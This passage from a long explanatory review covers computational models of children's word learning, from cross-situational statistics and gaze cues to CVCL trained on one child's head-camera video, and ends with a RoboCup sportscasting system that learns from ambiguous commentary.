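With further rounds, the probabilities of the correct pairings approach 1. Yu's own equations use the probability of an object given a word, which gives the same numbers here because the example is symmetrical.

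EM learns what "dog" refers to without assuming, as elimination does, that two words never share a referent. The probabilities of the different words for BALL must add up to 1, so as "ball" becomes a more likely name for it, "dog" becomes less likely, and EM assigns more of the credit for "dog" to DOG. A misleading scene also does less damage than under strict elimination, because it shifts the probabilities without permanently ruling anything out.

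### Following the speaker's eyes

Counting treats every object in view as an equally good candidate. People usually look at what they are talking about, so their gaze could narrow the choice a great deal. Yu, Ballard and Aslin (2005), in *The Role of Embodied Intention in Early Lexical Acquisition*, tested how much gaze helps, first with people and then with a program.

They recorded a Mandarin speaker telling the story in a children's picture book. Twenty-seven English speakers who knew no Mandarin, in three groups of nine, went through the 216-second recording five times. One group only heard it. The second also saw the book from a fixed camera behind the speaker, and the third also saw it from a camera on the speaker's head, with a cross marking where the speaker was looking.

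The three groups scored 51.1%, 65.4% and 80.6% on a test of telling words from fragments or phrases, where guessing would give 50%. The two groups that had seen the book also matched words to pictures. Both beat chance, and the group with the gaze marker did much better than the other. Of the speaker's 612 fixations, 506 were on objects mentioned in the story. The speaker usually looked at an object shortly before naming it, but said 9% of the names while looking at something else.

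The program's data came from six adults who told the same story in English, as if to a child, while wearing a camera, an eye tracker and position sensors. From about 660 utterances, the program extracted strings of phonemes that recurred while the speaker was looking at the same object, then used expectation-maximization (EM) to choose among the possible pairings of strings and objects. It gave the right meaning to 88.2% of the words it had segmented correctly, and found 73.1% of the available word-meaning pairs. Without the eye and head data, it had to pair each utterance with every object in the scene, and it did significantly worse at both segmentation and meaning.

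The experiments show that knowing where a speaker is looking is very useful, but the program got this information more easily than a child does. It was given the speaker's own view of the page and the measured position of the gaze on it, while a child facing a parent has to work out from the parent's eyes what the parent is looking at.

### Inferring what the speaker means

A learner can't observe what a speaker intends to talk about, but the speaker's gaze is evidence of it. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) included this intention in their model in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*. The model infers the lexicon and the speaker's intended referents together, since knowing either one helps to infer the other.

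The model assumes that a speaker picks some of the objects present to talk about, or none of them. The speaker then produces words in one of two ways. With probability γ, a word refers to one of the chosen objects and comes from the lexicon's names for it. Otherwise the word does some other job, as "look" and "the" do. For a lexicon L and a set of intended objects I, the probability of the words in an utterance is:

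P(words | I, L) = ∏ [ γ × (average over o in I of P_R(w | o, L)) + (1 − γ) × P_NR(w | L) ]

The product runs over the words w. P_R is the probability of choosing w as a name for o, and P_NR is the probability of w when it refers to nothing. If the speaker intends no object, the γ term is zero. Because the intended objects are unknown, the program adds up the results for every possible set of them, then multiplies across all the utterances. It also multiplies by e^(−α|L|), where |L| is the number of entries in the lexicon, so an extra entry raises the score only if it explains enough more of the speech to outweigh this penalty. A search program then looks for the lexicon with the highest score.

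Frank and colleagues tested this on two roughly ten-minute videos of mothers and infants playing with toys, taken from a public archive of child language. For each line of the transcript, they listed by hand the medium-sized objects the infant could see. The table gives scores for the lexicon and for identifying the intended objects in each utterance.

| Model | Lexicon precision | Lexicon recall | Lexicon F1 | Intended objects F1 |
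|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting co-occurrences | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mutual information | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Translation, objects given words | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Translation, words given objects | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Inferred intentions | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The new model's main advantage is precision. It found no more correct words than mutual information did, but it had hundreds of chances to pair an object with "the" or "look" and avoided them, because it could treat those words as referring to nothing. Its lexicon had 24 entries, about two thirds of them correct. The mistakes included pairing both "on" and "put" with a toy ring. The model's lead in identifying the intended objects was much smaller.

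The comparison needs some care because the new model had three adjustable settings and the competing models had one. When two of its settings were estimated from the data, its lexicon score fell to 0.46, still about twice that of the best competing model. The translation model also scored considerably lower than Yu and Ballard had reported on the same videos. Frank and colleagues suggested that differences in the transcripts, the lists of visible objects and the lexicon used for scoring could all have contributed. Such differences matter because there were only 20 minutes of video.

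The model also reproduces a well-known habit of children. A child who sees a toy bird and an unfamiliar object and hears "dax" usually takes the word to mean the unfamiliar object. The model makes the same choice without a rule that each thing has only one name. If "dax" meant bird, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody had said it during all the earlier talk about birds.

In an earlier version of the work, *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested social cues directly. They recorded by hand what the mother and infant were looking at and touching, and the program learned from these records to rely on the infant's gaze and the mother's hands. These cues let it infer that "see that?" was about a toy cow, although the sentence names no object. They did not improve the lexicon on the full set of utterances, but on half of the utterances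 they raised the best F1 from 0.37 to 0.43. Social cues may therefore matter most when a learner has heard a word only a few times, since repetition can eventually give the same benefit.

### Many candidates or one guess?

All these programs track many possible pairings at once. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people do the same.

Yu and Smith (2007) gave adults 18 made-up words for 18 unusual objects. On each trial, participants saw two, three or four of the objects and heard their names, with nothing to show which name went with which object. Each word occurred six times, and the training took less than six minutes. Participants then chose a picture for each word from four options. They learned about 16 of the 18 words when trials showed two objects, and about half when trials showed four. In a later article, Yu and Smith described learners as tracking which words and referents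 do and don't occur together, across many pairings, much as they track sequences of sounds to find the words in speech.

Different ways of learning can produce the same high final score, so the score alone can't establish which one people used. Frank and colleagues ran their model and all its rivals on Yu and Smith's materials, and all of them, including simple counting, found every correct pair. A learner that remembers only one guess per word could also do well by keeping a guess that fits the next scene and replacing one that doesn't.

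To distinguish the two accounts, Trueswell and colleagues (2013) asked adults to choose a referent each time they heard a word, and looked at what they chose after a mistake. Suppose someone hears "ball" while seeing a ball and a dog, and wrongly chooses the dog. The next time they hear the word, they see a ball and a shoe. Someone who had kept a tally would now favour the ball, since it was there both times, while someone who remembered only "dog" would have to guess again. Participants who had been wrong did no better than chance the next time, which the researchers took as evidence that people test a single guess.

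Other results fit neither account completely. Yurovsky and Frank (2014) ran two large experiments and concluded that people do some of both. In their model, attention and memory limit how well a learner can track which words and objects occur together. A learner can therefore favour one candidate and still remember something about the others, but may look like a single-guess learner when there is too much to remember. Other evidence also suggests that memory limits learning. *Cross-Situational Learning* (2011) reports that people can learn words even when each scene leaves many possibilities open, but more slowly and less reliably as the possibilities increase. They also do worse when other words come between occurrences of the one they are learning.

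It is less clear how much this explains about children. Yurovsky (2018) argued that successful experiments show what infants can do, and that researchers have been too quick to conclude that this is how infants become good at learning words. Eye-tracking during play also suggests that infants face a different problem from the one in laboratory tasks. When a parent names a toy, an infant is often looking at just one object, which is equally likely to be the right or the wrong one. The infant may have fewer candidates to track than an adult looking at four pictures, but be more likely to miss the correct one.

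### What the programs start with

Most of these models, like the football program, relied on people to decide beforehand what words could mean. Frank and colleagues' program received a list that might contain **bear**, **rattle** and **cow**. It did not have to find the bear in the picture or recognise it from another angle, and the list left out the bear's ears, colour and actions. Siskind's algorithm could learn verbs because its input included events, but these came as ready-made formulas. Frank and colleagues noted that needing such formulas made the algorithm difficult to apply to recordings of real speech.

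Yu's 2005 model worked without part of this help by learning categories of objects along with their names. It began by grouping pictures that looked alike, which might put red cars and green cars in separate groups. If both groups tended to occur with the word "car", the model could merge them. On recordings of the picture-book story, it put 82.9% of the images in the right category, compared with 62.3% when it used appearance alone. A classifier trained with the correct label for every image reached 85.3%. Words can therefore help a learner decide which things belong to the same category. However, Yu used commercial speech recognition to turn the stories into text, and the model had only 12 animals to learn.

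Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Acquisition Model for Multimodal Word Categorization*, went further by training a program on ordinary photographs and about 280,000 written captions describing them, with no list of objects. A neural network assigned each photograph to some of 150 initially meaningless clusters, while a table of probabilities assigned words to the same clusters. Each one's assignments provided the training signal for the other, in a procedure similar to EM. The resulting clusters were sensible but probably differed from the categories a person would have written down. One contained "skis", "sled", "parka" and "gloves", which belong to the same scenes but are not the same kind of thing.

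## Can word meanings be learned from one child's recorded experience?

Berger and colleagues' program learned from captions, which people write to describe what is in a picture. Parents' speech is harder to learn from because parents often talk about things their child can't see. Children also manage with much less data. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) noted that the most effective language models of the time learned from roughly a thousand times as much language as a typical child receives. The pictures that models learn from also mostly show the world from an adult's viewpoint, as Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The BabyView dataset*. Success on such data doesn't show whether a child's own experience contains enough information to learn from.

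To find out, researchers have put cameras on children's heads. The SAYCam collection contains nearly 500 hours of video from three children, known as S, A and Y, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of roughly 6 and 32 months. BabyView, the newer collection from Long and colleagues, uses a camera with better sound and a taller field of view, which makes it more likely that an object will be in the picture when someone names it. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) lists 433 hours of BabyView recordings from 28 infants at home.

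### How CVCL learns

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of S's recordings, made when S was 6 to 25 months old. The data consisted of 37,500 transcribed utterances and 600,000 video frames, or about 16 frames per utterance. They estimated that the recordings covered about 1% of S's waking hours over the period, and between 0.8% and 2.2% of the language S heard.

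The model, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), has two parts. An image encoder turns a video frame into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. This encoder first learns from S's video alone, without words or labels. CVCL then adjusts only the encoder's final layer while learning words. A language encoder gives each word a vector of the same length and averages the vectors of all the words in an utterance. Averaging discards word order, so CVCL can't distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog".

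For each utterance, CVCL picks one of the accompanying frames at random. It then compares every frame in a batch of N pairs with every utterance in the batch. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, set out the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L_frame = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ) ]

L_utterance = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ]

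L = ½ L_frame + ½ L_utterance

vᵢ is the vector for frame i, uᵢ is the vector for its utterance, and vᵢ·uᵢ measures how similar they are. In L_frame, the top of the fraction depends on how well a frame matches its own utterance, and the bottom adds up the frame's matches with all the utterances in the batch, including its own. The fraction is therefore the probability that the model assigns to the right utterance for that frame, out of all those in the batch. When this probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty, and the penalty grows as the probability falls. L_utterance works the same way in the other direction, using the probability of the right frame for each utterance, and L is the average of the two.

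The constant τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and a frame's similarity is 0.3 with its own utterance and 0.2 with the other. The frame's own utterance gets a probability of 81%, compared with only 52% without τ, and the penalty is 0.21. If training raises the similarity of the correct pair to 0.4, the probability rises to 95% and the penalty falls to 0.06.

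This is a form of cross-situational learning. Each time someone says "ball" with a ball in view, training moves the vector for "ball" a little closer to the vectors of frames that show balls. Words like "the" have little effect, for the same reason as in CELL. Unlike Frank and colleagues' program, CVCL doesn't start with a list of the objects in each scene. But if two utterances in a batch are both about a ball, the loss wrongly penalises a match between one utterance and the other's frame.

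### Familiar rooms and new pictures

Vong and colleagues tested CVCL much as psychologists test infants. They gave it a word and four images, and it chose the image whose vector was most similar to the word's. One test used frames from S's videos, covering 22 categories such as "crib", "car" and "stairs". The other used pictures of single objects on a white background, from 64 categories whose names occurred in the training transcripts.

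| Model | S's own surroundings (22 categories) | New pictures (64 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| CVCL trained on shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled images | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled version had the same frames and utterances as CVCL, but in random pairs. It did little better than guessing, so CVCL must have learned its word meanings from what S saw while people were speaking. The version with an untrained image encoder shows that CVCL also depended heavily on what the encoder had already learned from S's video.

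On images of S's surroundings, CVCL scored within about five points of CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, over ten thousand times as many pairs as CVCL. This small gap somewhat overstates CVCL's ability, because the test limits how high any model can score. A frame from a home may show a table, a toy and a hand at once, and the "wrong" images may also contain the named object. CLIP also did poorly on vague categories such as "floor". On the clean pictures, which each showed one object, CLIP scored 99.4% and CVCL 34.7%.

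Some of what CVCL learned still carried over to new pictures. It scored above 50% on 16 of the 64 categories and between 25% and 50% on another 42. Its average was lower partly because the pictures looked unlike anything in S's videos and partly because many of the words were rare. "Ball" had 481 training examples, while "kayak", "pizza" and four others had three each.

The researchers also estimated how much harder it is to learn from ordinary speech than from labels. When they trained the classifier on only 1% of the labelled images, it scored 65.9% on the 22 categories, slightly more than CVCL. From the number of examples each model had received, they calculated that one labelled image was worth at least seven natural uses of a word.

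CVCL did badly on "hand", and the researchers traced this to S's parents, who mostly said the word while S was playing with sand. CVCL therefore linked both "hand" and "sand" to sand. The images closest to "stairs" formed two groups, one of indoor wooden stairs and the other of a blue set outdoors. CVCL had learned to represent both kinds with a single vector, without a built-in rule for doing so, but these were the particular stairs in S's life. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a match. The maps often picked out balls and cars correctly but were less reliable for cats and paper.

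### Three children

A result from one child could depend on that child's home or on how the parents talked. Vong and Lake therefore extended the work to all of SAYCam. Only part of S's recordings had manual transcripts, so they used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, to transcribe the whole collection, including the videos already transcribed by hand. This produced 266,000 utterances paired with 1.77 million frames. Whisper was poor at telling speakers apart, so the data mixed the children's speech with that of adults.

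The researchers checked the effect of the automatic transcripts by training on the same videos of S that CVCL had used. Accuracy on the 22 categories was 56.9%, compared with 61.6% for the original. The new model also had a different image encoder, so the transcripts may not account for the whole difference. A model trained only on videos of S that CVCL had not used did just as well, at 57.1%. This is evidence that the original result did not depend on training and testing with frames from the same recordings. Training on all of S's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as the original CVCL had, raised accuracy only to 63.2%.

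Vong and Lake then trained separate models for S, A and Y, and tested each on 41 categories in frames from that child's own videos. They tried three designs:

- CVCL's averaged word vectors, with information about each word's position added.
- A small transformer, a network that can adjust how it represents a word according to the words before it.
- The same transformer, which also had to predict the next word in each utterance.

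Every design did better than chance for every child, and none was consistently best. The transformer's ability to use context may not have helped, because the test supplied only a single word. Accuracy varied more between children than between designs. It was 51% for S and 49% for Y, but the best model for A reached only 43%. After watching some of the videos, the researchers suggested that A's parents were often talking to each other about things out of view.

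That explanation is plausible but untested. Each child's test used different images, so A's test may also have been harder. Some of S's test frames came from videos in the training set. Each model was also tested only on its own child's surroundings, so the results don't show how well a model trained on S's home would recognise objects in A's.

### When speech and view do not match

Recordings from other families have the same problem. In the BabyView recordings that Tan and colleagues studied, CLIP scored only about one utterance in eight as closely matching the view. To check these scores, they asked 80 adults to match utterances with frames, choosing from four options. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the adults performed at about chance but still better than CLIP, so CLIP probably misses some real connections.

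Adults' speech matched what was in view more often than children's speech did, and longer utterances matched more often than short ones. "Here are your blue shorts with the dinosaurs" gives a learner more information about the scene than "Hi baby". Utterances with concrete words also matched better. This may be partly why tests of these models concentrate on nouns, the words the recordings illustrate best.

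CVCL matches one whole frame at a time with the whole utterance. *Objects Before Words* describes BabyMind, a model meant to make this matching more specific. It takes several frames from around an utterance, divides each into regions that may be objects, and links similar regions across frames. The utterance then needs to match only some of these tracked objects, and the model can also treat it as referring to none of them.

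This raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.8% on 15 categories chosen not to overlap. The gains were largest for things that are often small or partly hidden. Accuracy rose by 13 points on both "basket" and "foot", but fell by 11 on "ball". On new pictures of single objects, the gain was only about one point. The results come from a single training run of each model, so a difference of this size could be partly luck. BabyMind also gets its regions from a separate segmentation program, so it tests how much it helps to have objects already picked out, not whether a child's video is enough to learn to pick them out.

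Video clips might improve on still frames, particularly for learning verbs. Shi and colleagues trained a model similar to CVCL on short clips of S's recordings paired with speech. Its visual processing was weaker than CVCL's, at least for recognising objects. With a simple classifier trained on the encoders' outputs, their best video encoder reached 60.8% on clips from S's videos, while an image encoder trained on the same child's recordings reached 74.7%. This test was about objects, so it gives little indication of whether clips help with words for actions.

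### A model that answers in words

CVCL can only score how well words and images match. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAYCam to train a model from scratch that takes images, video and text as input and answers in words. They adapted ten test tasks from a standard assessment for infants and toddlers, then trained the model on examples of most of them before testing it. The tasks included counting, remembering which animals had appeared before, and choosing the picture that matches a word.

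The model averaged 63.9% across eight of the tasks, where guessing would give 31.8%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released by OpenAI in 2024, averaged 74.6%. But the new model was weakest on the tasks most relevant to word learning. It scored 32.4% on picture vocabulary, only slightly above the 25% from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 93.7%. The new model did about as well as guessing on the two tasks for which it had received no examples, one of which also involved matching words with pictures.

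Speech that doesn't match the video does not seem to be the main cause of the low score. When the researchers replaced the parents' speech with GPT-4o's descriptions of the video, the vocabulary score rose only to 34.3%. This score is hard to compare with CVCL's because the test included words for actions and used wrong answers that were similar to the right one in sound or meaning. Still, it suggests that success on CVCL's 22 categories is some way from a toddler's vocabulary.

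Wang and colleagues also used CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, to discard frames that matched the speech poorly. Although the model itself was trained from scratch, the selection of its training data depended partly on information from outside the child's recordings.

### Do these models learn as children do?

In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, the psychologist Bowers (2025) accepts that networks can learn to associate words with objects from one child's recordings. But he objects to using this as evidence against the view that children are born with expectations about language. He argues that the networks' training conditions and learning resources differ too much from a child's to support conclusions about what children need.

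He also points to three differences in what people and networks learn:

- Children who hear only a degraded language can create a new, well-structured one, and networks do not.
- Networks learn artificial languages of kinds that no human community could speak about as easily as they learn possible human languages, and people do not.
- People learn language best during a limited period early in life. Networks show no such period unless researchers build in something that produces one.

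These differences mostly concern the structure of language and when people can learn it. They are stronger objections to claims that networks learn grammar as children do, which Bowers also discusses, than to the narrower claim that CVCL can learn what "ball" refers to. The mismatch in training is the more serious objection to the claim about CVCL.

CVCL learned from about 1% of S's waking experience, as still images, and it couldn't reach for a toy or hear the emphasis in a parent's voice. These disadvantages don't undermine its success, since learning with less makes a stronger case that the task is possible. Its advantages over a child do matter. Warstadt and Bowman argue that a model can prove something is learnable under human conditions only if it has no significant advantage over a human learner. CVCL had transcripts that marked where each word begins and ends, and it went through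 its data many times in shuffled order, while a child experiences each day once.

*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection about repetition. A version of CVCL trained on shuffled data for 400 passes scored 57.3% on the 22 categories. With a single pass through the data in the order S experienced it, accuracy fell to 27.5%, close to chance. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they give a model few useful contrasts, and new material can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

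Their own system, BabyCL, also takes in the recordings once and in order, but it stores past experience and replays examples from it during training. It divides the video into events of about three minutes and trains its image encoder to tell them apart while learning words. BabyCL reached 43.4%, compared with 36.4% for a simpler system with a similar amount of replay, so the gain did not come from replay alone.

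This shows that a model can learn some word meanings without shuffling all of a child's experience in advance. It only partly answers Bowers, because BabyCL's visual store can hold the equivalent of 60% of the video stream, and the system returns to stored examples repeatedly. With a store of 12%, its best score dropped from 45.0% to 38.5%, only about a point above the simpler system. People also remember past events, but they presumably don't store more than half of the images they have ever seen. BabyCL also kept CVCL's other advantage, the written transcripts.

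Vong and colleagues drew a more limited conclusion than the one Bowers rejects. Some theories hold that children must begin with strong constraints on what words can mean, partly because learning would otherwise be too difficult. CVCL weakens that argument for common nouns, because it learned many of them with relatively general methods. It doesn't show that children lack such constraints, since a child and a network could learn the same words from the same scenes in different ways. The researchers explicitly allowed that such constraints might play a role, along with social cues and reasoning.

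Comparing the mistakes children and models make would be a better test than comparing their scores. If children learned as CVCL does, for example, a child with S's experience should tend to confuse "hand" with "sand". Researchers would also need to give children the same tests as the models. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues were beginning to collect such data for their ten tasks, and expected it to take a couple of years.

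## How can a program learn from sports commentary without being told which event each comment describes?

A program that learns from football commentary has to tell "Pink8 passes to Pink11" from "Pink11 passes to Pink8", so it can't ignore word order as CVCL does. It also has to learn verbs, which most tests of the head-camera models left out. Its input is easier to interpret, though, because it receives a list of events instead of pictures.

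### Why simulated football

Chen and Mooney wanted to work with whole sentences about a changing scene with several participants, without having to solve computer vision first. So they used the RoboCup simulation league, where teams of software players compete on a simulated pitch. Their software extracted the events from the simulator's detailed record of each match.

Other groups had built automatic commentators for RoboCup, but they wrote the sentence templates themselves. Chen and Mooney's program had to learn its sentences from people's commentary.

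Most of the events involve the ball. In Chen, Kim and Mooney (2010), in *Training a Multilingual Sportscaster*, the five most common are:

- *ballstopped*: the ball's speed falls below a minimum.
- *kick*: a player has the ball at one moment and not at the next.
- *pass*: a player gains the ball from a teammate.
- *turnover*: the player with the ball and the last player to have it are on different teams.
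- *badPass*: a pass ends with an opponent gaining the ball.

One action can produce several events in the log almost at once. If the purple goalkeeper tries to pass and Pink8 gets the ball, the log may contain a kick, a bad pass and a turnover.

### The commentary

Two people watched the finals from 2001 to 2004 and typed comments in English, and the software recorded the time of each comment. Their 2,036 comments averaged just under six words and used a vocabulary of 454 words. One person produced another 1,999 comments in Korean. The four matches contained about 10,700 events, and more than half of these were *ballstopped* events.

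Timing was the program's only clue to which event a comment described. Chen, Kim and Mooney called the five-second pairing "a very coarse estimate" on their project's web page. Comments had more than two candidate events on average, so over half of the pairings had to be wrong.

A short stretch of the English data shows what the program had to work with:

| Comment | Problem for the learner |
|---|---|
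| "Purple goalie turns the ball over to Pink8" | The candidates include both badPass(Purple1, Pink8) and turnover(Purple1, Pink8) |
| "Purple team is very sloppy today" | No event in the formal language means this |
| "Pink8 passes to Pink11" | The right event is there, among others |
| "Pink11 looks around for a teammate" | Nothing happened in the preceding five seconds |
| "Pink11 makes a long pass to Pink8" | The right event is outside the five-second window |

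The researchers dropped the 168 English comments that had no candidates. About 18% of the remaining 1,868 had no correct candidate. Sometimes the event detector had missed the event. In one match, a free kick interrupted a pass from Pink3 to the goalkeeper, so the log never recorded the pass that the Korean commentator described. A longer window would have captured some of the missing events but also given every comment more wrong candidates.

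To measure success, the researchers marked by hand the correct event for each comment that had one. The learning programs did not receive these marks.

### Two programs that learn from correct pairs

Chen and Mooney built on two existing programs, KRISP and WASP. Both learn semantic parsers, but both expect somebody to have paired each sentence with its correct meaning. They also need a grammar for the formal language. The football grammar has rules such as these:

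S → pass(PLAYER, PLAYER)

PLAYER → pink8

Under the first rule, a complete meaning can be a pass between two players, and under the second, Pink8 is a player. The grammar describes only the formal language, not English.

*Using String-Kernels for Learning Semantic Parsers* (Kate and Mooney, 2006) introduced KRISP, which trains a separate classifier for each rule. The classifier for the pass rule learns to recognise words that indicate a pass. At first, its positive examples are all the sentences whose meanings use the rule, and its negative examples are all the others. In later rounds, KRISP narrows the positive examples to the phrases that seem to express the rule.

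The classifiers judge how similar two strings are by counting the sequences of words they share. The words must be in the same order, but there can be gaps between them. "Pink8 passes to Pink11" contains 15 such sequences, from single words up to the whole sentence:

| Compared with "Pink8 passes to Pink11" | Shared sequences |
|---|---|
| "Pink8 passes back to Pink11" | 15 |
| "Pink8 kicks to Pink11" | 7 |
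| "Purple goalie turns the ball over to Pink8" | 2 |

The last sentence shares "to" and "Pink8" only as single words, because they come in the opposite order. KRISP also adjusts the count for the length of the strings. This measure lets KRISP recognise new wording that only partly matches what it has learned, and helps it cope with errors in its training data.

To parse a sentence, KRISP tries different ways of dividing the words among the rules and multiplies the classifiers' probabilities for each. Suppose the classifiers give the pass rule a probability of 0.9 for "Pink8 passes to Pink11", the rule for Pink8 a probability of 0.8 for "Pink8 passes", and the rule for Pink11 a probability of 0.9 for "to Pink11". The score for pass(Pink8, Pink11) is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If the kick rule gets only 0.3 for the same sentence, no meaning built from that rule can score above 0.3,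 so KRISP chooses the pass.

KRISP can interpret sentences but can't produce them, so it could not commentate on a match by itself. WASP can do both. Wong and Mooney (2006), in *Learning for Semantic Parsing with Statistical Machine Translation*, treated the formal language as another language to translate into. WASP first uses a word-alignment program from machine translation to find which words tend to occur with which grammar rules. It aligns words with rules because the formulas are full of brackets and commas that correspond to nothing in English.

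From these alignments, WASP builds a grammar in which every rule has two sides:

| English side | Formal side |
|---|---|
| PLAYER passes to PLAYER | pass(PLAYER, PLAYER) |
| PLAYER kicks to PLAYER | pass(PLAYER, PLAYER) |
| pink goalie | pink1 |

A probability model then chooses among the possible translations. Because every rule pairs English with a formula, the grammar also works in reverse, as Wong and Mooney (2007), in *Generation by Inverting a Semantic Parser That Uses Statistical Machine Translation*, showed. To describe a meaning f, the program looks for the sentence e with the highest value of:

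Pr(e) × Pr(f | e)

Pr(f | e) is the probability, according to the parser, that the sentence has the right meaning. Pr(e) is the probability of the sentence as English, which the program estimates from short word sequences in its training data. If the program used only Pr(f | e), it would accept clumsy sentences as long as the parser could interpret them, and if it used only Pr(e), it would favour common phrases even if they didn't fit the event.

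### Guessing the pairs and retraining

Without the correct pairs, both programs face the circular problem that EM solves for single words. Kate and Mooney had dealt with it in KRISPER, an extension of KRISP for sentences with several candidate meanings:

1. Treat every candidate as correct and train KRISP on all the pairs. A sentence with n candidates gives each pair a weight of 1/n, so a sentence with many candidates doesn't count for more than a sentence with one.
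2. Use the new parser to score each sentence with each of its candidates.
3. Keep the best-scoring candidate for each sentence, without assigning the same event to two sentences.
4. Train KRISP again on the pairs it kept.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 5% of the pairs change.

The first parser is poor because most of its training pairs may be wrong. But a correct pairing tends to recur more often than any particular wrong one. For example, "passes to" appears with a pass much more often than with a corner kick. The first parser therefore scores the correct pairs slightly higher, and each round of training can widen the gap.

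Unlike EM, which divides the credit among candidates, KRISPER commits to one candidate per sentence after the first round. Kate and Mooney found that this worked better than keeping all the candidates with weights, because by then the parser could usually identify the right pairs fairly well and the others mainly added noise. They had tested KRISPER only on artificial data, partly because there was no suitable collection of real ambiguous examples before the football commentary.

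Chen and Mooney applied the same loop to WASP and named the result WASPER. They also tried KRISPER-WASP, in which KRISPER chooses the pairs and WASP learns from them to parse and generate sentences. They wanted to combine KRISP's tolerance of errors with WASP's ability to generate sentences.

### How a mistake reinforces itself

If a parser repeatedly makes the same mistake in an early round, the next round trains it on that mistake.

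The comment "Purple goalie turns the ball over to Pink8" could describe either a bad pass or a turnover. Both events happened and involve the same two players, so the names can't show which one the comment describes. The program has to learn which event "turns the ball over" expresses. The four matches contained 566 turnovers but only 371 bad passes, and this difference could help separate the two. But if the parser has already connected "turns the ball over" with *badPass*, it will choose *badPass* whenever both are available.

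Correct examples of bad passes don't help the parser much with comments that are worded differently. Chen and Mooney pointed out that training on "Player1 made a bad pass" with the right event does not affect how the parser interprets "turns the ball over". The parser can still learn that both phrases mean *badPass*, just as it has to learn that "passes to" and "kicks to" can both mean *pass*.

Their alternative, WASPER-GEN, scores pairings in the opposite direction. It generates a sentence describing each candidate event, measures how closely each sentence matches the actual comment, and keeps the event whose sentence matches best.

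A simplified example shows why this can help. Suppose a match has 11 comments about lost balls, each with both a bad pass and a turnover as candidates. Five use "turns the ball over to" and should go with *turnover*. The other six use "makes a bad pass to" and should go with *badPass*. After an early round, the program has these pairs:

| Wording | Paired with *badPass* | Paired with *turnover* |
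|---|---|---|
| "turns the ball over to" | 4 | 1 |
| "makes a bad pass to" | 6 | 0 |

WASPER starts from a comment's wording and uses it to choose the event. Four of the five comments with "turns the ball over to" are paired with *badPass*, so WASPER switches the fifth to *badPass* too, replacing the only correct pairing.

WASPER-GEN generates a sentence for each possible event and compares it with the comment. The most common wording for *badPass* is "makes a bad pass to", which appears in six of its ten comments, so the program would describe the bad pass as "Purple1 makes a bad pass to Pink8". For the turnover, its only example gives "Purple1 turns the ball over to Pink8". This is much closer to the comment, so WASPER-GEN chooses *turnover*. It does the same for the other four comments with this wording, and all 11 comments now have the right event.

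This depends on having enough correct examples. If only three comments had used "makes a bad pass to", the most common wording for *badPass* would have been "turns the ball over to". WASPER-GEN would then have generated the same sentence for both events and had no basis for choosing between them. Chen and Mooney recognised that several events could end up with the same description, but thought this was unlikely because people vary their wording so much. The same formal event occurs many times in a match, while commentators almost never repeat a comment exactly. Each type of event therefore collects many examples, so the correct ones can outnumber the mistaken ones.

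WASPER-GEN compares the generated sentence with the comment using NIST, a machine translation score based on the words and short word sequences that two sentences share. The better-known BLEU score would not have worked because, in its usual form, it gives zero to any pair of sentences without a matching four-word sequence, and few comments were long enough for such matches to be common. The researchers also tried using the probability of the comment given the event, but it gave poor results. They suggested that NIST helps because it gives credit for partial matches, and because the program's best sentence for an event changes little when some training pairs are wrong.

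### Learning what is worth mentioning

A commentator also has to decide which events to mention. The ball stopped 5,817 times, for example, and listeners don't want to hear about every one. Chen and Mooney's program learns what to mention using Iterative Generation Strategy Learning (IGSL), which estimates how often people mention each type of event. IGSL uses only the candidate events for each comment and the number of events of each type in the whole match, not the words of the comments.

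At the start, IGSL gives every event type the same estimate, 1. It then repeats two calculations:

share of a comment's credit for one candidate = estimate for its event type / sum of the estimates for all the candidates

new estimate for an event type = total credit for that type / number of events of that type in the match

The second calculation can give more than 1 because the same event may be a candidate for several comments. When it does, IGSL reduces the result to 1.

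Suppose a comment has five candidates, one of each common type. All the estimates are equal in the first round, so each candidate gets 1/5 of the credit. IGSL updates the estimates using the credit from every comment in the match. The table uses invented totals for a match with 75 comments.

| Event type | Share of this comment | Credit from all comments | Events in the match | New estimate | Next share of this comment |
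|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ballstopped* | 0.20 | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| *kick* | 0.20 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| *pass* | 0.20 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| *turnover* | 0.20 | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| *badPass* | 0.20 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

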